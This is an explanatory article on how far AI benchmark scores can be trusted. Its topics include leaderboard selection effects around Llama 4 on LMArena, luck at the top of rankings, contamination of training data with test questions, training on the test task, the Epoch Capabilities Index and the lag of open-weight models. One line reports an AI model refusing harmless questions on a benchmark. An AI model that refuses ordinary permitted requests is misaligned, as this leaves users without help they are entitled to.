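When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for its Maverick model. The announcement, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, attributes the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. LMArena published over 2,000 of the votes, and The Decoder reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

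In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and said it was changing its own policies. Meta responded that it experiments with many versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article adds that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled the entry as experimental.

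LMArena then tested the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, and quotes a social media post that puts it in 32nd place. Meta's GPQA score for Maverick was much less misleading. Meta reported 69.8%, while Vals AI measured 69.4% and Epoch AI 67%.

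Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They combined records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they collected random matchups from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. A company could test many versions and publish only the best score.

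The highest of many noisy ratings would tend to be too high even if every version were equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

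LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena's own analysis found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. The response adds that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, that LMArena's testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit several versions.

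LMArena is right that a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each rating has a margin of about 20 points. But a company that picks the best of many results benefits from this noise. With such margins, the best of 27 identical models would initially be rated about 22 points too high. New votes would correct that error, but the company would still gain from finding the version whose style voters like best, which is closer to what happened with Llama 4. LMArena considers this selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the main point, that companies could hide their other scores.

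The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. LMArena said the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open models. Including open-weight models brings its total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

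This data could help a company tune its models for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues say ArenaHard results correlate closely with LMArena's, so the data seems likely to improve leaderboard results too, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

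LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

### Luck at the top of the table

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem even when nobody hides a result. When many similar models are ranked, the one in first place is likely to be both good and lucky, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

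Xu and colleagues measured how much the first-place score was inflated by chance on SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries at the time. They repeatedly drew random samples of tasks, ranked the models on each sample and checked how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the first-place score was inflated by 0.9 points, so the two tied leaders' 79.2% should be about 78.3%. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model did so in 26%. They found no clear winner among the thirteen models in the top group.

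The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the records may therefore have been due to luck in which tasks were chosen. The total rise over the year is much more reliable evidence of progress than any single increase.

Xu and colleagues estimated that the first-place score was inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, more than one model was in the top group. As a check, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Their correction cut the average error for first place from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

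Broad rankings are more reliable than fine-grained ones. *AI Cartography* (2026) adjusted a large leaderboard for noise and found that about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did.

### One right answer or sixteen

A single-try score also doesn't show how consistently a model answers correctly. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built their benchmark from 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers.

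The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each of the four questions in a group, are all correct. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try score on that question is 83%, but the chance that four answers drawn at random from those six are all correct is only one in three. The strictest score multiplies these chances across the four questions.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
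| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

A model's single-try score doesn't determine its strict score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly over all its attempts, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. Its strict score is much higher because it fails a few questions almost every time and is nearly perfect on the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol has a slightly higher single-try score than Gemini 4 Carbon but a slightly lower strict score, though both differences are well within the margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points on its strict score by refusing to answer some harmless questions.

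More reasoning made models more consistent. When reasoning effort was raised from low to high, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right stayed near 100%. The gain was 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row right.

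## Test questions and test-like material in the training data

A benchmark score is useful mainly for predicting how a model will handle new questions. If the model saw the test questions in training, its score may partly reflect memory. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Andy Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) define this overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. It can arise when people post tests online, when test builders reuse public text such as Wikipedia, or when companies train later models on questions that testers sent to earlier ones.

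The training data may contain exact copies of test questions, paraphrases of them, or material that only resembles the test, such as multiple-choice exercises for a model that will take a multiple-choice exam. Many developers add such exercises deliberately, and few researchers consider this cheating.

### How developers look for copies

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI checked for overlap between benchmark questions and GPT-3's training data. OpenAI compared the model's score on a whole benchmark with its score on the "clean" questions, which shared no long stretch of text with the training data. A lower clean score suggests that overlap inflated the result. The check flagged 29% of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the clean score was 3 points lower. On three reading tests, it flagged more than 90% of the questions, which left too few clean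 ones for an easy comparison.

For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for 50-character strings that appeared in both the test and the pretraining data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). OpenAI concluded that overlap had very little effect on the scores.

Andy Zhang and colleagues doubt such assurances. They write that OpenAI claimed leading results for GPT-4 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and that the model later solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorized old problems. However, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a low Codeforces rating, based on ten recent contests, so memorized problems probably did little to raise the published figure.

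Meta published more detail for Llama 3. For each test question, it calculated the share of tokens that belonged to an eight-token sequence also found in the pretraining data, and flagged the question if the share exceeded a threshold. It then subtracted the model's score on the unflagged questions from its score on the whole benchmark. Following *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), Meta chose the threshold for each benchmark that gave the largest statistically significant difference between the two scores. The table shows some results for the 405-billion-parameter model.

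| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Estimated gain from overlap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 95% | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 85% | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 52% | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 1.3 |
| MATH | 1% | −0.2 |
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |

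The large gains are hard to interpret because flagged and clean questions may differ in difficulty. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, the clean score comes from only one question in twenty, and those questions may be harder than the rest. The last row matters most because MMLU and HumanEval were headline benchmarks, and Meta's method flagged so many of their questions that Meta could not estimate the effect.

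The percentages also depend heavily on the method. For Llama 2, Meta flagged 8.4% of HellaSwag, about a tenth of the Llama 3 figure, but it required longer matches covering at least 80% of a question's tokens. Meta found that the largest Llama 2 model's clean score on MMLU was 0.9 points below its overall score. Without access to Meta's training data, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag and 8.7% of MMLU, close to Meta's 8.4% and 11%.

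When the training text is public, outsiders can measure overlap directly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool for very large collections of text and uses it to check 24 benchmarks. For each question it calculates

η = 50-character strings found in the training text ÷ all 50-character strings checked

A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

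### What text matching misses

One GSM8K problem begins, "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week," and asks how many pages he writes in a year. Suppose the training data contains a worked solution to another problem: "Every Monday and Friday, Maria sends three handwritten pages to each of two cousins. What is her yearly total?" Both answers are 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The two problems have no two consecutive words in common, so eight-token matching detects no overlap and η is zero.

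Matching also produces false positives. Andy Zhang and colleagues found matches on stock phrases from law school admission tests and on the definition of a prime number, which appears in HumanEval. These matches don't show that the training data contained the test questions themselves.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies of test questions can leave behind discussions of the questions, parts of their solutions and synthetic text based on them. Synthetic text is a growing concern because developers now use trillions of tokens of it, and the model that generated it may have been trained on the test questions.

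*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the training data of OLMo 3 and found that paraphrased test questions were widespread, even though the Allen Institute had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on paraphrases raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a similar control benchmark stayed flat. Gains on MBPP, a programming test, did carry over to HumanEval, another programming test, so paraphrases can also teach something more general.

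Developers can search for paraphrases of test questions by comparing meanings, at least in small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about 5 million pairs, using exact matching, a search for near-copies and an assessment of meaning. Comparing the same test items with the 3.15 billion web documents in OLMo 3's final mix would involve about 10 trillion pairs, so a developer would first need to narrow them down with a filter that takes little compute.

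Detecting contamination from a model's behavior is harder still. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detectors on models that researchers deliberately trained on benchmark questions. One detector, Max-K%, initially ranked a seen question above an unseen one about 78% of the time. After 110 steps of reinforcement learning, this fell to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another method still scored about 70%, but that is too unreliable to determine whether a model was contaminated.

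### A new version of GSM8K

Researchers can avoid the detection problem by writing questions that no model has seen. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM1k, a benchmark of 1,205 word problems in the style of GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the answers didn't match. The team also kept the size of the answers similar to GSM8K's.

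Comparing scores on GSM8K with scores on the new GSM1k problems is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

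The most affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on it, and Gemma, Yi and CodeLlama showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. This difference is consistent with the wider lag of open-weight models on private benchmarks. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A small drop in one model is therefore weak evidence compared with a consistent drop across a family, which is much stronger.

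Leaked questions explain only part of the drop. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, but the rank correlation was just 0.36. The public training data of Llemma, a mathematics model, contained a few GSM8K problems, yet its score barely dropped. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, although the model assigned the text a fairly low probability. Hugh Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on synthetic feedback gave Math-Shepherd information about the solutions.

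"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" also considers why the leading models' scores held up. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A more plausible explanation is that a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it saw the old ones. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size.

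### Training on the test task

New questions in an old format don't reveal whether a model has practiced the format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this kind of preparation in 56 base models with up to 70 billion parameters. They estimated each model's compute as 6ND and fitted a formula for its accuracy, A:

A = g + α × max(0, log C − c) + θR

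Here g is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the level of log compute at which scores start to rise above guessing. R is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because reports from late 2023 onward describe more training of this kind. Alibaba, for example, put instructions and answers into Qwen's pretraining data, and Meta used benchmark results to choose the data mix for Llama 3.

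The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared the copies with the originals.

| Difference in accuracy, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
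| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models over older ones, after the same practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |

The newer models' lead disappeared once every model had practiced, and practice alone gave older models a similar lead over their unpracticed copies.

Changing the question format had a similar effect. In the usual versions of HellaSwag and of ARC, a school science test, researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the tests as multiple choice, the lead grew to 11.4 points on HellaSwag and 12.0 on ARC. On MMLU, removing the list of options cut the lead from about 7 points to 0.8. The questions were the same in both formats,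 so memorization is unlikely to explain the difference. The newer models' lead came mostly from being better at multiple choice, and not necessarily from greater knowledge.

Comparing models after equal practice measures how well they do once specialized. That may not be what a buyer wants to know, because someone who uses a model as released benefits from whatever preparation it has had. But a researcher measuring how much developers gained from better methods should not count practice for MMLU as a general improvement.

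### Should developers have to report overlap?

Andy Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes results on a public test should also release the training data or publish statistics on how much it overlaps with the test. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians report confidence intervals. They would let each developer choose how to measure the overlap.

A 2024 study checked the flagship models of 30 developers and found that nine met a fairly low standard for reporting overlap between training data and test questions. Four of the nine, including OLMo and StarCoder 2, had public training data. The other five, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, came with a published overlap analysis or an account of how the developer had filtered out test questions. Google gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro to meet the standard, and the remaining 20 developers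 had published no analysis. Using stricter standards, Islam and Zaman gave none of 41 releases credit for reporting overlap, and Wan and colleagues found that no company discloses it adequately.

The lack of a published contamination analysis is little indication of whether a score is inflated. Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic had published none for their flagship models. Microsoft's and Mistral's model families scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, but the Claude models did not.

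A serious objection to requiring developers to report overlap is that there is no agreed method for measuring it, so the numbers would be hard to compare. Meta's two figures for HellaSwag, for example, were as far apart as 8.4% and 85%. A developer could also choose a method that finds little overlap. Andy Zhang and colleagues proposed a common protocol with shared tests and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but most developers had too little incentive to adopt it.

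Computing demands and secrecy are weaker objections to publishing overlap figures. Searching trillions of tokens takes substantial computing, but developers already process the same text to remove duplicates. An overlap figure for MMLU would reveal very little about which books or websites a company used.

Private tests are harder to leak, but outsiders must trust whoever runs them. Newly written questions are useful only until a model trains on them, and replacing them regularly makes long-term trends hard to follow. Some test builders include a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers filter the test out of training data, but copies of the questions often lack it.

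Requiring developers to report test material in their training data would be useful, but the usual statistics would mostly catch exact copies. To detect the effects of other test-like material, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends that developers also report results on a second benchmark from the same field as a control. If a model improves on the main test but not on the control, it has probably learned something specific to the main test.

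### What happens to a scaling trend

Test questions that leak into the training data inflate benchmark scores, by up to 8 points on GSM8K for the most affected models and by little for the leading ones. If the inflation were the same for every model, it would raise the trend line without changing its slope. Training on test-like material is a bigger problem for measuring trends because it increased over time and varied between developers.

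Test-like material in the training data can make one model family look much better than another. As released, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia, an older open family, at equal compute. The Pythia models did no better than guessing, and making them larger didn't seem to help. After all three families were trained on the same test-like material, their scores followed nearly the same trend with compute.

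Training on test-like material also makes newer models look more efficient. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of compute for older and newer models, and measured the improvement as the area between the two lines. When all models received the same amount of test-like training, the improvement shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. On these two tests, more than four-fifths of the apparent progress per unit of compute came from better preparation for the test.

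A larger study seems to contradict this. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Hanlin Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. They also found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME.

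The two studies can be reconciled. The earliest period in the larger study runs to June 2024, so it would not show a jump around November 2023. That study also covers models after post-training, when most have been trained to answer questions. Both studies suggest that pretraining compute predicts scores well once models have had similar training of this kind. The clearest exception is the hardest level of MATH, where the limit kept rising. Better methods, more training on test-like questions, or both could explain the rise, and benchmark scores alone can't separate these explanations.

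## Putting models on one scale and measuring the open-weight lag

Developers replace their headline benchmarks so often that two models released a few years apart may have none in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI has used the index to argue that AI progress sped up in 2024, and to estimate how many months open-weight models trail proprietary ones. The evidence for a speed-up is good in mathematics and programming but weaker for capabilities in general. Recent estimates of the lag range from three to ten months, mainly because researchers use different benchmarks and different rules for what counts as catching up.

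### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind the index. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks vary less in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

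Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, making the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Only 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, so many models had to be compared indirectly, through other models. To make these indirect comparisons more reliable, the researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

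Here is a made-up example with three models, called Old, Middle and New. Suppose the slopes are already known from other models.

| | Easy test (slope 1) | Hard test (slope 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | Not tested | 50% |

Old scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Middle scores 88%, which puts it 2 units above Old, because σ(2) = 0.88. On the hard test, Middle scores 12%. Since σ(−2) = 0.12 and that test's slope is 2, Middle is 1 unit below the test's difficulty. New's capability equals that difficulty, so New is 1 unit ahead of Middle and 3 units ahead of Old.

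Neither test alone would have measured this gap well. By the same formula, New would score 95% on the easy test and Old would score 0.2% on the hard one. But the result depends heavily on Middle's scores. If Middle's training data had included the easy test's questions, and it would otherwise have scored 73%, the true gap between Old and New would be 2 units. One inflated score matters less when many models link the tests, but inflation across a whole generation of models doesn't average out.

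The formula works equally well with many different scales. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points.

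The scale's zero is arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores has no meaning, and GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A difference between scores is meaningful only as a change in the odds of a right answer on a given benchmark. On WinoGrande, a gain of 24 points multiplies those odds by about 2.7, which would take a model from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, the same gain raises the odds by more.

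Each ECI score also has a margin of error, which Epoch AI estimates by resampling the benchmark scores and refitting the index many times. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had a score of 158 (range 155 to 166) and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had 152 (range 148 to 159). A resample can push both scores in the same direction, so the overlap between these ranges doesn't mean the two models are tied. Epoch compares two models by checking which is ahead within each resample.

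A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### The acceleration of 2024

To check whether the pace of progress had changed, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest ECI score to date when they came out. It then compared a straight line through these points with a line that bends once. The bend fit best at April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

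A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch used two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. Both favored the bent line, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. But 17 points are few for a line with four parameters, and the usual small-sample correction would cut the first factor to about 4. When Epoch resampled the points, the bent line scored better in 90% of resamples on one criterion and about 80% on the other.

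The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its start. The earlier trend also includes a very slow year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, when the top score rose by only 1.5 points, and GPT-4's own score could be anywhere from 115 to 133. Epoch didn't test a smooth exponential curve in this analysis, so the change may have been more gradual than the bend suggests.

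Ho and colleagues found nearly the same thing. They also placed the bend in April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. Their result is weak confirmation because both analyses use largely the same scores. The 1.95-fold increase also fell just short of doubling, their threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time.

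Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. They did this for four measures:

- the ECI;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- the time horizon published by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time;
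- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

Progress on the first three measures sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted it best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data don't give a precise growth rate.

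Reasoning models are therefore the most likely cause, although OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting bend and shortly after the end of Epoch's interval. The bend probably comes early because Epoch's line has to be continuous, so it fits a sudden jump by starting to climb beforehand. Ho and colleagues note that every model to set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer by then, and the scores don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

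WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained them much for these conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

### Are the units real?

A trend line on the ECI is meaningful only if ten points at the bottom of the scale represent as much progress as ten points at the top. Critics argue that they don't, and that this equality is only an assumption built into the formula. Under the logistic curve, an improvement from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts for 1.8 times as much as one from 50% to 60%. If the formula used a straight line instead, the first improvement would count for half as much as the second. IQ tests have the same problem, since nothing guarantees that the step from 85 to 100 is as large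 as the step from 130 to 145.

Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did. This supports the index as a predictor of scores, but it also means that the scores don't determine the right spacing between models. Stretching the top of the scale would make recent progress look faster without changing the order of any two models. The order and the broad picture are much more reliable than the exact spacing, and the choice of curve matters most for small differences between neighbouring models.

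The second objection is that people build benchmarks to suit current models. Many new tests appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are trained for. If these tests shifted the index toward such skills, the newest models would seem to improve faster in general when they had mainly improved at those skills. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. The formula corrects for slopes, but only if every benchmark follows a logistic curve.

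METR's time horizon may not be independent evidence either. It combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend bends at about the point where models complete the first set. The trend on WeirdML, which was a single test throughout, didn't bend. That fits the objection and Epoch's explanation equally well.

Ho and colleagues have partial answers. They refitted the index 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed, and the overall growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also compared recent benchmarks that leading developers report with recent ones that they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The index also predicts METR's time horizons better than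 a typical single benchmark does (an R² of 0.85, against a median of 0.62).

None of these checks tests the bend in the trend. Removing benchmarks at random won't help if most of the recent ones share the same bias. I think models probably began improving faster at mathematics and programming in 2024, since three measures agree and there is a plausible cause. It is much harder to say whether general capability grew twice as fast. Epoch itself warns that the speed-up may not extend to work whose results are hard to check automatically.

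### Estimates of the open-weight lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a proprietary model first reached its score. Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, with an ECI score of 151.6. The first proprietary model to score that high was Gemini 3 Pro, on November 18, 2025, so the lag was five months. By May 28, no open-weight model with an ECI score had scored higher, and the lag had grown to just over six months. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, so an average over several months is more informative than the figure for any one date.

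Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes most of the published estimates. Two government bodies have made their own. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results on hacking skills that July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

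| Date | What the estimate covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
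| September 2026 | Epoch's test of furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch's cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

In November 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI had put the lag at about a year.

The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier proprietary one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model could catch up while its best estimate was still lower. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 5% rule gives the shortest lag that the data allow, while requiring a higher score is closer to what most readers would assume.

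Open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, even under the same rule. The comparison in the table covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each level, it measures the time between the first proprietary model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The longer lag on private tests suggests that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on public test questions or on material resembling them. The drop that some open-weight families showed on GSM1k, the rewritten school mathematics test, supports the same explanation.

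Other differences may account for part of the gap. The private set includes all the tests classed as reasoning, so open-weight models could be weaker at reasoning. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have made proprietary models look better. Testers also usually run more proprietary models, which gives those models more chances of an early lucky score.

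For its cyber estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

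AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ. At list prices, 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On tasks where more attempts help, the lag could therefore be shorter than AISI's figures for someone with a fixed budget.

Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, which was 6 to 7 months behind. AISI had warned in July that its own result couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two proprietary models that had made unusually large advances in April. Epoch's figure is at the long end of AISI's range, possibly because those advances were harder to match, but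 the two sets of tests are too different to be sure.

The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. CAISI's eight-month figure applies only to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and comes from a comparison of leading American and Chinese models, not of proprietary and open-weight ones. AISI put the same model five months behind on its short cyber tasks, and behind a seven-month-old Claude model on the network attacks. V4-Pro had no ECI score when Epoch AI made its May estimate. Missing results can make the lag look too long, as Epoch AI noted in October 2025, when it had too few results for gpt-oss-120b.

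It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's list describes open models as "getting closer to matching the most capable proprietary systems", but its ECI estimates of the lag rose from three months to four. That isn't good evidence of a change, since the 90% interval for the first estimate was 1.1 to 5.3 months and the two estimates cover very different periods. AISI found that the cyber lag, which was between 6 and 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, had since narrowed. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

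### Why points and months disagree

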